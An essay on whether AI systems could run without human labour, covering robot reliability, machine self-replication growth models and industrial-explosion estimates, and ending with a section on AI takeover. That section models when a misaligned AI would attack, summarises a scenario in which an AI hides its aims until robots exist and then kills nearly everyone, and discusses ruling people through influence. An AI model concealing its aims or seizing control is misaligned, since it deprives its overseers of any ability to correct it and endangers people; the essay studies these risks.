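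How long a robot lasts and how often it breaks down matter most for Lee's argument, but these figures are much harder to find than prices. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* reports that makers have tended to count machines shipped, tasks demonstrated and hours logged. In October the Chinese maker AGIBOT proposed a better measure, which multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a benchmark. A hundred robots that each work ten hours at 60% of the benchmark would score 600 hours. This measure would reveal idle robots, but it leaves out the time technicians spend on repairs.

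Without such figures, there are only anecdotes. Understanding Robots reports that some older machines from Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. Better control software would not have fixed that, and a trial lasting a few days might never have revealed it. Hindustan Times says more generally that it is much easier to build a robot that can do a task once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. The article predicts that robots will start with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps in the home.

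The two sides may each be right about a different problem. Recent evidence suggests that control has been the main obstacle to getting a robot to do a task at all. That evidence is very little help in judging whether the robot could keep doing the task for five years, which an AI without people would need its machines to do.

### Robots that make robots

If robots could build and repair other robots, frequent breakdowns would matter less. Engineers have pursued this since at least the 1970s, when a Japanese government study planned a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750, and forecast that such factories would be able to expand and reproduce themselves. Freitas and Zachary report that Fanuc's 1980 plan for a robot-making plant called for annual output to grow from about $70 million to $300 million in five years while the workforce doubled from 100 to 200. Output per person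 would roughly double, but the plant would still need more people.

Freitas and Zachary expected a feedback loop in which robots would make robots more cheaply, cheaper robots would find more uses, and the extra demand would pay for more automation. The loop has not removed people from factories, where they still do the jobs that are hardest to script. Cotra and Lee mention picking things up and putting them down, bringing parts to the robots, and repairing the robots.

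Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics company Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble copies of itself will exist in less than two years. That would be a real advance, but it would match only phase A of the NASA team's scale, in which people supply the parts and the robot assembles them. Other factories would still have to make the motors, batteries and chips.

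### Cheap machines and one person

Lee's doubts come largely from two kinds of robot that he has covered as a journalist. The first is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. About six years before the debate, Lee watched these robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects some mixture of the engineering needed to make them reliable, the labour needed to maintain them, and thin profits.

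The second is the driverless car. Lee says that ten years ago the software of the robotaxi company Waymo handled 99% of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects it to take years more to build enough of them and get permission to run them before most taxis are driverless.

These examples support Lee on timing, but the driverless car supports Cotra on the cause, because the vehicle was ready long before its software. The delivery robot is better evidence for Lee, since its hardware and software both worked and it still spread slowly. It may be a poor guide to chip factories, though, because a company that saves a little money on each lunch delivery has much less reason to hurry than one that can't get enough AI chips.

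Lee also thinks that companies will have little use for general-purpose robots for a long time. For most tasks, a simpler machine that is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair can already do 90% of the work. A company can buy that machine and hire one person to set a box of parts beside it. A humanoid that walks over to fetch the box costs more and breaks more often. Robots can even create work. Greengard's article describes Japanese care homes where staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and typically stopped using the robots within days.

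Cotra expects physical work to follow the same course as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with methods specific to each. Developers then automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, by training one kind of model on a very broad range of material. She sees factory robots as the equivalent of the chess program, and self-driving cars as somewhere between that and the broadly trained models.

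A middle option is for a company to keep its cheap specialised machines but run them with a general-purpose control model. This could work if one model can learn a new body from a few hours of data, as DeepMind reports. A wheeled cart with an arm might then bring the box of parts, and the factory could run without people or humanoids.

### Two forecasts

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

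Lee's and Cotra's forecasts differ partly because they assume an AI population needs different numbers of robots. Lee talks of 100 million or a billion, and Cotra of millions. Suppose that makers produce 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, and that none of the robots wears out. They would have made 10 million in about 10 years, which fits Cotra's date if that many are enough. They would reach 100 million in a little over 13 years and a billion in about 17, which fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for the build-up. Lee's estimate starts only once somebody has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, which he thinks is a long way off. Cotra's forecast also assumes large gains in AI's general intelligence, and it allows for routes that need few robots, such as tiny self-replicating machines.

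Both of them said what would change their minds.

| What to watch | Whose test | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether general-purpose robot control improves or stagnates | Cotra | It has improved very quickly since September |
| Whether robot hands improve, and whether $100 million could buy a great one | Cotra | Hindustan Times reports that the best match human dexterity, but DeepMind's July results with five-fingered hands were mostly below 50% |
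| How fast factories turn out humanoids | Both | Output is still tiny beside the millions that either of them thinks an AI population would need |
| Cost | Lee | Unitree's average price fell 72% in two years |
| Ease of repair | Lee | Makers publish little that would show it |
| How much of the AI production stack machines have taken over | Cotra | Nobody has drawn the map that would show it |

The clearest progress has been in robot control. Cotra said that total stagnation there would make her forecast a later date for the robot route, but control has improved instead. The record on price should also move Lee somewhat towards her view, since he said cost was one of the things he would watch.

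Lee treats the number of humanoids as the most important sign, but Cotra does not. If that number grew rapidly, even with mediocre robots, Lee would conclude that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly while humanoids stayed rare, that would suggest to him that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress towards self-sufficiency, as long as it kept taking over more of the stack. If cheap specialised machines with general-purpose control, rather than humanoids, spread through mines and chip factories, Cotra would see progress, while Lee's test would still suggest a lasting need for people.

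## How fast could machines multiply without human workers?

If a humanoid robot cost $30,000 and worked all 8,760 hours of the year in place of people whose labour costs $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and repay its cost in about six weeks. No robot can do this yet, but Binder uses the calculation to show how cheap machine labour could become. It does not by itself show that the number of robots could double every six weeks.

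An economy of such robots would grow much more slowly. After six weeks the robot has earned the $30,000 price of a second robot, but other machines have to make the second robot, and its price covers only a small part of what those machines cost. If a robot factory lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots includes about a tenth of the factory's cost. But to double the number of robots in a year, the economy has to build a second factory in that year and pay for all of it from a single year's output. The same is true of the steelworks that supply the factory, the mines that supply the steelworks and the power stations that supply them all. The wage would also fall, because a robot with no machine to operate and no materials to work on is worth much less than $30 an hour.

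### The von Neumann growth model

The growth rate therefore depends on how quickly the whole set of machines can reproduce itself. Von Neumann's work in economics shows how to calculate this. Let x be a list of what each industry produces in a year. A records the running inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the electricity in a tonne of steel. B records the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs per unit of annual output. If a fraction d of that stock wears out each year and the economy grows at a rate g, its output has to cover the running inputs, the replacements and the new equipment:

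x ≥ Ax + (g + d)Bx

The maximum growth rate, which economists also call the von Neumann growth rate, is the largest g for which some mix of outputs satisfies this condition. People consume nothing in this model, and robots and computers appear in A and B like any other equipment.

Take an economy with two industries, one making machines and the other making materials, including energy. A unit of machines uses up 0.4 units of materials, and a unit of materials uses up 0.2. To produce one unit a year, the machine industry needs a stock of 0.5 units of machines. The materials industry needs 1.5, since mines and power stations take a lot of equipment. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If m is the output of machines and r the output of materials, then

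r = 0.4m + 0.2r, so r = 0.5m

m = (g + 0.1)(0.5m + 1.5r) = (g + 0.1) × 1.25m, so g = 0.7.

With 125 units of machines installed, this economy makes 100 new ones a year. Of these, 12.5 replace worn-out machines and 87.5 add to the stock, so the stock grows at 70% a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or almost exactly one year.

With unlimited materials, the machine industry alone could double in a little over four months. Most of the delay comes from having to expand the mines and power stations too. Shifting machines from materials to machine-making would not help. Moving 10 of the 125 machines, for example, would leave the machine factories short of materials and reduce their output from 100 to about 87.

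This example assumes that new equipment starts work immediately. In reality, a factory ties up steel and concrete for months before it makes anything. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate k without delays, and each new piece of equipment starts work a time L after the economy has committed the resources for it. The equipment that starts work today then comes from the output of an earlier and smaller economy, so the growth rate has to satisfy

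g = k·exp(−gL).

With k = 1 a year and a lag L of half a year, the growth rate g is about 0.70 a year, and the lag lengthens the doubling time from about eight months to twelve. Delays matter more as growth speeds up. With the same lag, raising k to 2 increases g only to 1.13, and raising k to 10 increases it only to 2.65.

### What American industry could do

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this model to real industries in a 2026 series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The series relies mainly on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from all the others. Binder added official data on how much equipment each sector holds, how fast it wears out and how many hours a week factories run. He then replaced every worker in the model with robots and computing power, and kept all other production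 methods the same.

| Assumptions | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Central cost, with construction and delivery lags | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Solar power, otherwise current methods | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Production redesigned for cheap labour | 1–2 | 4–8 months |

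These estimates all assume that factories run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with normal stops for maintenance. At the hours American factories keep, the central estimate falls from 0.79 to 0.56. The lag estimates also assume that AI-run projects match the fastest construction on record and never wait for permits. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

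Replacing the workers lowers the rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, because even in an economy built for growth, robot-making would be about 1.4% of output and data centres about 0.5%. The computing cost is the least certain input. It depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. The tenfold case covers only part of this range.

The solar figure comes from a version of the model that leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, so it should be compared with the 1.15 that the same version gives with today's fuels. Switching to solar power therefore more than halves the growth rate, because panels and batteries take a lot of equipment and energy to make before they produce anything.

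These results do not seem to be unique to the United States. Binder found similar rates for other rich countries in less detailed international data, though he could not find reliable figures for China.

### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy with the right mix of industries, which no existing economy has. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. America has many restaurants and clothes shops but few factories that make machines for other factories.

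Binder therefore also modelled the transition, starting from full automation and holding people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity grows the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. It takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Scrapping shops and offices for their parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and the rest would work poorly as factories.

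Even if every job became automatable tomorrow, the first few years would look more like an investment boom than explosive growth. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. He thinks factories might well employ more people during the boom.

### Redesigning production

Keeping 2017 methods makes the estimate too low in one respect. Those methods suit an economy where labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap, and an automated economy would reverse both. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment today. In an economy that doubles every year, it would soon be a negligible part of the economy's machinery, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be a better investment.

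The adjustment Binder trusts most removes what companies provide only for their workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and raises the rate with lags from 0.68 to 0.88. He also considers running average plants more like the best ones, and going back to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it used less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage if cheap robots replace the fifty people. The maximum rate at which American industry could reproduce itself with free labour has more than halved since 1947, as firms have bought machines to save on wages.

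Different combinations of these changes give rates of about 1.3 to 1.8, and Binder's central range is 1 to 2. These figures are much less certain than the 0.68. Only 97 of the 398 sectors were similar enough to compare with the older tables, and the most optimistic estimates of how much cheaper designers could make each type of equipment came from Claude and weren't based on measurements.

### A year by other routes

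Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already reached a similar figure in *The industrial explosion*, using two much simpler methods. The title is their term for accelerating growth in which automated factories build more automated factories.

One method compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as that capital is worth. (The essay prints both figures in billions. They must be trillions, but the ratio is the same either way.) Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could cut this time by a factor of two to four, leaving a year or less after some allowance for construction time.

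The other method begins with a robot that costs $100,000. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and the robot does six times as much work because it runs day and night and matches the best workers, so it pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, but cheap AI design and management shorten it to about one year.

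These estimates offer less independent support for Binder's than they seem to, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory comparison. That comparison also counts food and clothing made in factories as machinery, and leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to expand alongside the factories. Binder's tables deal with both problems. For reference, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

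Davidson and Hadshar extend Binder's first calculations by asking how growth would speed up as makers gained experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, their growth rate doubles. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Across the whole economy, costs have halved after about three doublings. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling to halve in cost, while some chemical and energy industries needed ten. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need between one and five.

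Suppose robots start by doubling their numbers once a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, so mathematically, growth becomes infinitely fast by then. In practice, some physical limit would stop the acceleration first. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks for machines, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

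They also check whether the Earth would fill up before robots could multiply that fast. Makers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids, while 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion. That leaves room for 30 doublings, after which their learning curves imply doubling times ranging from a few days to less than a second.

Counting robots exaggerates how much learning is left, though, because other industries start from a much larger base. The world already uses roughly 18 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and 5% of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts, nine doublings away. Energy industries have needed between two and ten doublings to halve their costs. If energy supply at first doubled once a year, and its doubling time fell at the same rate as costs, nine doublings would cut that time to between two weeks and six months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge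 that slower learning in some other kind of equipment could limit how fast robots multiply.

### Could an economy double in weeks?

Binder reaches a similar limit for energy with a different argument. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day, even if nothing else uses energy, so it needs at least a week to double.

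Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. If the number of panels doubled every few weeks, each one would need to last only about a year, and it could be little more than a thin film with a protective coating. Binder designed a minimal system along these lines, with batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Building it takes about 0.90 megajoules for each watt it delivers on average. One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system generates the energy used to build it in 0.90 / 0.0864, or 10.4 days.

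The factories that make the panels and cables take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have spread their cost over little output, so this burden rises with the growth rate. With g measured per day, Binder's estimates give

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1,

where 154g is the contribution of the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days, or 16 once the model includes the time it takes to process materials and build the factories. His other designs, with shorter power lines or no batteries, also come out between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend twelve days in transit at every step.

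This is a limit on energy supply, and the rest of the economy might grow much more slowly. When Binder made energy free in his model of present-day industry, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5, which means more than five months per doubling. For the economy to double in weeks, machine tools, vehicles, robots and chips would all need redesigns as radical as the one he gives the solar panel. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but says complex machines are harder to reason about from first principles. The panels also depend on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. At about 100 terawatts, the panels would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium, so the design would have to change or the iodine would have to come from seawater.

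### Chips

Advanced chips could be a bottleneck because so few companies can make them. Binder argues that an automated economy could afford to spend far more on chips, since they would be a small part of it. It could also make up for slow construction by starting factories early. If chip output had to double every year and a new factory took two years to build, the industry would always need three times its existing capacity under construction. That would be extraordinary for the chip industry, but it would take only a modest share of an automated economy's output.

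The weakness in this answer is that input-output tables measure equipment in dollars and assume that twice the money buys twice the equipment. This is reasonable for steel beams but doubtful for ASML's lithography machines, because money can't quickly double the company's specialised suppliers or its tacit knowledge. Binder has said that he has not studied semiconductors in detail and that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. He also agrees that needing a thousand times more computing for AI than he assumes would slow growth considerably, though he expects falling computing costs to remove this constraint fairly soon.

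The shortage would probably be worst at the start, when the economy had only today's chip factories to expand from. Chipmakers might partly relieve it by making more of the older kinds of chip, which don't need the newest lithography machines but use more electricity for the same work. The objection gives good reason to expect a slower transition than in Binder's model, but less reason to doubt the growth rate after the transition.

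### Raw materials

As companies use up the best ores, they have to dig deeper and process more rock. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the equipment needed to mine a tonne of copper would double or triple over the first several doublings of the economy, and that the equipment needed for iron would grow to about 1.5 times as much. Mining is such a small part of the economy that the extra equipment for all metals together lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

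Oil is a bigger problem. Building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves. If oil and gas took five times as much equipment to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Solar or nuclear power would avoid this, but growth would be slower, with a doubling time of about a year and a half.

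Copper may matter more than its effect on the growth rate suggests. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so each doubling of the economy needs as much copper as all the previous ones combined. Estimates of the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are between 5 and 6 billion tonnes, enough for about three doublings. In ore below about 0.1% copper, most of the metal is trapped in ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would have to switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant. They already use it for power lines, and it works in motors too, though the motors are about 30% larger. A machine economy could therefore keep growing past three doublings, but not with exactly the 2017 methods in the model.

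### Consumption

American companies make things because people want to buy them, and nobody wants twice as many cars every year. This limit on demand would not matter in Cotra's thought experiment, where the people have died. While people are still in charge, they can choose to consume more of the output or to stop expanding production.

Consumption slows growth without preventing it. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, mainly because extra factories are little use without extra workers. Binder finds that if the owners of an automated economy reinvested half of its output, both the economy and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months. A more cautious calculation, which also includes lags and costlier mining, gives a doubling time of about 2.2 years.

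Binder thinks rivalry would keep reinvestment high. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces more than twice as much as the second. The argument is plausible for an arms race, but less convincing if one country dominates or rivals have agreed to limits. No economic model can predict which of these situations will arise.

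### Slow adoption

A technology can work well for years before most companies use it, as Lee found with delivery robots. Binder replies that slow adoption delays an industrial explosion but does not stop it, because exponential growth quickly makes up for a small start. He estimates that the economy's total output would double in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into a fully automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. He adds that a ban in one place would send the factories somewhere else, and that some country would always be tempted to allow them.

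The twelve-year figure assumes that the small sector can already make everything it needs. A real one would fall far short of that at first and, like a lunar factory that imports its chips, could grow only as fast as its suppliers. Slow adoption by a few suppliers would hold back the automated sector even if its owners reinvested every dollar.

Vasco Grilo made a broader criticism when he shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This seems right. The tables show how fast factories could multiply if machines did all the work, and the likelihood depends on whether and when machines will be able to do it. Binder says economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he allows that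 they may be right.

### Tasks that resist automation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the most developed argument for slow growth. He calls the tasks that machines can't do "weak links", because they limit the whole economy as the weakest link limits a chain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

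Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. Production needs many different tasks, and a number σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one body. At σ = 1 or more, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines do tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and do them in unlimited quantities, output grows by a factor of

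(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, an estimated third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. If machines did 95% of all tasks without limit, and people had to do the other 5% forever, output would rise by a factor of 20^0.43, or about 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at their remaining tasks.

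Binder considers almost the same case and gets a much larger number. He argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks can help with the last one. Twentyfold growth is about 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years at one doubling a year.

The numbers differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the freed workers. The formula that gives 3.6 holds the labour on each remaining task constant. If everybody moved to those tasks, each would have 20 times as many workers, and in the simplest version of Jones and Tonetti's model output would rise about 72-fold (20 × 3.6). Binder's twentyfold comes from setting σ to 0 in that model, so it is cautious if people can move, but that is a demanding condition. An office worker with an earpiece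 could soon be carrying parts, but would be of little use to a chip factory short of experienced engineers. The remaining tasks may also be scattered over thousands of sites, as Lee expects.

Once everybody is working on the last twentieth of the work, output can grow only as fast as machines take over what is left, unless the people themselves become more productive. For output to double again, machines would have to take over half of the remaining work, then half of what remained for the next doubling. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, halving about every 40 years. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated, and they call the measurement "heroic". Even so, for an economy to double every year, automation would have to be dozens of times faster than it has been in the past. Binder expects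 that somebody will have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time production has grown twentyfold.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts also depend heavily on the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Their weak-links model then gives explosive growth too, with income becoming infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

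Their critics mostly argue that AI will break the historical pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that could grow much faster than the human population. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a faster scenario from Jones, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The post predicts at least 30% by then because general-purpose robots should match a typical worker by about 2030. The blogger expects weak links to remain after that, but mostly ones like energy, which machines can produce more of. That seems correct if the robots arrive, but the 2030 date is a forecast, and the evidence on how long robots last is still poor.

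The two sides are also measuring different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, which includes everything people pay for. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades include looking after a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. A machine economy could expand without kindergartens, though it would need electrical work. Only weak links in the AI production stack would limit its physical growth, and there are probably far fewer of those than in the whole economy.

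An industrial explosion could be well under way while AI still needed as many people as it did at the start. In Binder's case, where humans still do one task in 20, the economy grows twentyfold while everybody continues to work in it.

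## Does needing people restrain an AI that wants power?

Even if machines could double their numbers every year, AI systems might be able to outthink people for years while still needing them to dig, build and repair. An AI that wanted power during those years would have a practical reason not to kill the people who kept it running. AI risk researchers disagree about how much safety this provides.

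### The argument for restraint

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, says that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that if everyone died now, the AI would also have destroyed itself, because the power would fail and nobody would replace the worn-out chips.

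The AI might hope to learn the missing jobs after people were gone, but its whole future would then depend on skills it had never used. Good robots would reduce this risk without removing it. AI Impacts points out that most people have hands capable of any manual skill, yet still find particular skills hard to learn. The AI could practise while people were alive, but AI Impacts thinks they would probably notice. A very intelligent system's lies about its aims are hard to detect, but people could much more easily tell if it was making semiconductors or running its own power grid.

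One of Yudkowsky's own points helps this argument. He stresses that people will get no second chance if they build a powerful AI with the wrong aims, and that hard problems are much harder to solve without repeated attempts. An AI that killed everyone would have a similar difficulty, because it would have to run the whole AI production stack without people and could not bring them back if it failed. However, it would have the advantage of choosing when to start.

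But Yudkowsky also says that a sufficiently capable AI would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the forum version of the AI Impacts essay, similarly argues that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have secured its independence, and would be unlikely to overlook the need for it. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) So AI Impacts and Yudkowsky are largely describing different AIs. They disagree mainly about how long AIs would be able to kill people but not replace them.

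### When would an attack pay?

Taking over has expected costs as well as benefits, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that we should not expect an AI to try it if the costs are larger. A simple model shows how dependence on people affects that comparison. Let p be the chance that the AI prevails in a conflict, and q the chance that it can then sustain its own hardware. Let c be the value of continued cooperation, as a share of the value of complete success. If an attack that fails at either step is worth nothing to the AI, attacking pays only if

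pq > c.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Situation | p | q | c | pq | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI still relies heavily on people | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | No |
| The AI could probably manage without them | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Yes |
| The AI could manage without them but would probably lose | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 | No |
| The AI relies on people but expects them to replace it soon | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Yes |

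With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, attacking becomes the AI's better option once q passes 0.4, so the AI doesn't need to be sure that it could survive alone. Nobody knows the real value of p either. According to a Lawfare review, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The value of c depends partly on how people treat the AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward r in every period. The AI values each period's reward at 99% of the one before, and in each period there is a 1% chance that people will shut it down for good. If it never attacks, its expected reward is r / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50r. If it attacks at once and wins, it gets 99r, minus whatever the conflict costs. Leaving out that cost, cooperation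 is worth about half as much as a successful attack, so c is about 0.51.

If people instead shut the AI down with a probability of 5% per period, c falls to about 0.17, and at 0.1% it rises to about 0.92. When people are more willing to shut the AI down, an attack may be less likely to succeed, but the AI also has less to lose. The last row of the table is an extreme case, where the AI does better to attack than to accept being replaced, even though attacking would probably destroy it.

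Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI then runs forever, which sets both p and q to 1. If q is 0.1 instead, the expected reward from attacking falls from 99r to about 10r, far below the 50r from cooperating, even if the AI is certain to win the conflict. In Saklakov's model the AI also attacks either immediately or never, because nothing about its situation changes. But q would rise as companies built more robots, which would give the AI a reason to wait.

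### Waiting for the robots

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an AI that waits before it attacks people. In the version where the United States keeps racing China, an AI named Agent-5 is advising some of the most powerful people in the American government by the end of 2027. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it works through ordinary politics. In 2028 it runs special economic zones, where it instructs construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs later merge into a successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030, when the robot economy has run out of room and people are in its way.

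The model shows why waiting could be attractive. Suppose waiting raises q from 0.1 to 0.9, and the AI has an 80% chance of getting through the wait without people discovering its aims or replacing it. Waiting and then attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.05 for attacking now and 0.2 for cooperating forever.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Needing people gives an AI a reason to delay an attack, but not to give up the idea. The reply also weakens AI Impacts' point about practice. People would certainly see an AI learning to run factories, but they would probably be paying it to do so. AI Impacts' example of an obviously dangerous request is asking an AI to design self-replicating space probes. A request to automate a chip factory, however, would look like ordinary business, and in *AI 2027* the governments want the robots for their own military build-up.

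But the delay is still useful to people. If they used it to get better at detecting bad aims, and the AI's chance of getting through the wait fell from 80% to 40%, waiting would be worth only 0.18 to the AI, slightly less than cooperating forever. In the scenario, people find evidence against Agent-5's predecessor, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. "AI 2027" compares guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story is therefore better evidence that waiting is a coherent plan than that an AI would follow it.

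### Ruling people instead of replacing them

An AI that needs human workers might take control and keep them working. It would then not need to sustain its hardware by itself, so the chance that people kept doing their jobs under its control would replace q in the calculation. If that chance were 0.9, an attack with p = 0.5 would be worth 0.45, the same as for an AI with an army of robots.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, works out when a very powerful AI would prefer this to simply taking everything. People in this model can neither punish the AI nor escape from it. The AI can seize a large amount S now and a small amount s in every later period, because people who have lost everything produce less. Or it can take a moderate amount T in every period. If it values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, it prefers the moderate amount when

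δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, chosen only for illustration, δ has to be at least 6/9, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan, and so to behave like a "rational autocrat" that leaves people enough to stay productive. By the same reasoning, a patient slave owner would provide food and healthcare if that increased output. Thompson finds this fairly reassuring, because it makes the complete destruction of humanity less likely. But the AI stays in control throughout, which is much less reassuring.

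*AGI & War* observes that most of the value of production now goes to human workers, with smaller shares for natural resources and equipment. An attacker that killed the workers would therefore destroy much of what it could gain. This gives an AI a reason to want control over people and to fight carefully. Having to win without wrecking its own supply chain could lower p.

AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to enslave or persuade all the people with the relevant skills, who are scattered around the world. But those people already cooperate with one another through their jobs. An ASML engineer repairs lithography machines for a salary, and could keep doing so without being loyal to an AI or even knowing that one was in charge. The AI would mainly need influence over the managers and officials who decide what the engineer works on. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains this influence by giving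 good advice, trading favours and lobbying, and the workers come to the factories for very high pay.

In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. That is a year before the factories reach a million robots a month, and more than two years before the AI kills people. If people can lose control before robots can replace them, their labour doesn't protect them from takeover, and the AI may gain control of that labour too. This is the strongest objection to the argument that needing people restrains an AI, because it doesn't depend on any advance in robotics.

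Such a takeover could still fail, especially while the AI needed tens of millions of people. Workers who learned that an AI was in charge might flee, sabotage their machines or fight. But a commenter on the forum version of the AI Impacts essay expects that the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for several human generations.

### Surviving on less

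One reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it doesn't think through the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. An AI without people wouldn't need to keep the whole stack running from the first day. It could run fewer copies of itself and use the remaining hardware for spare parts. Cotra adds that AIs could at first increase their numbers without new chips, by making smaller models or more efficient code.

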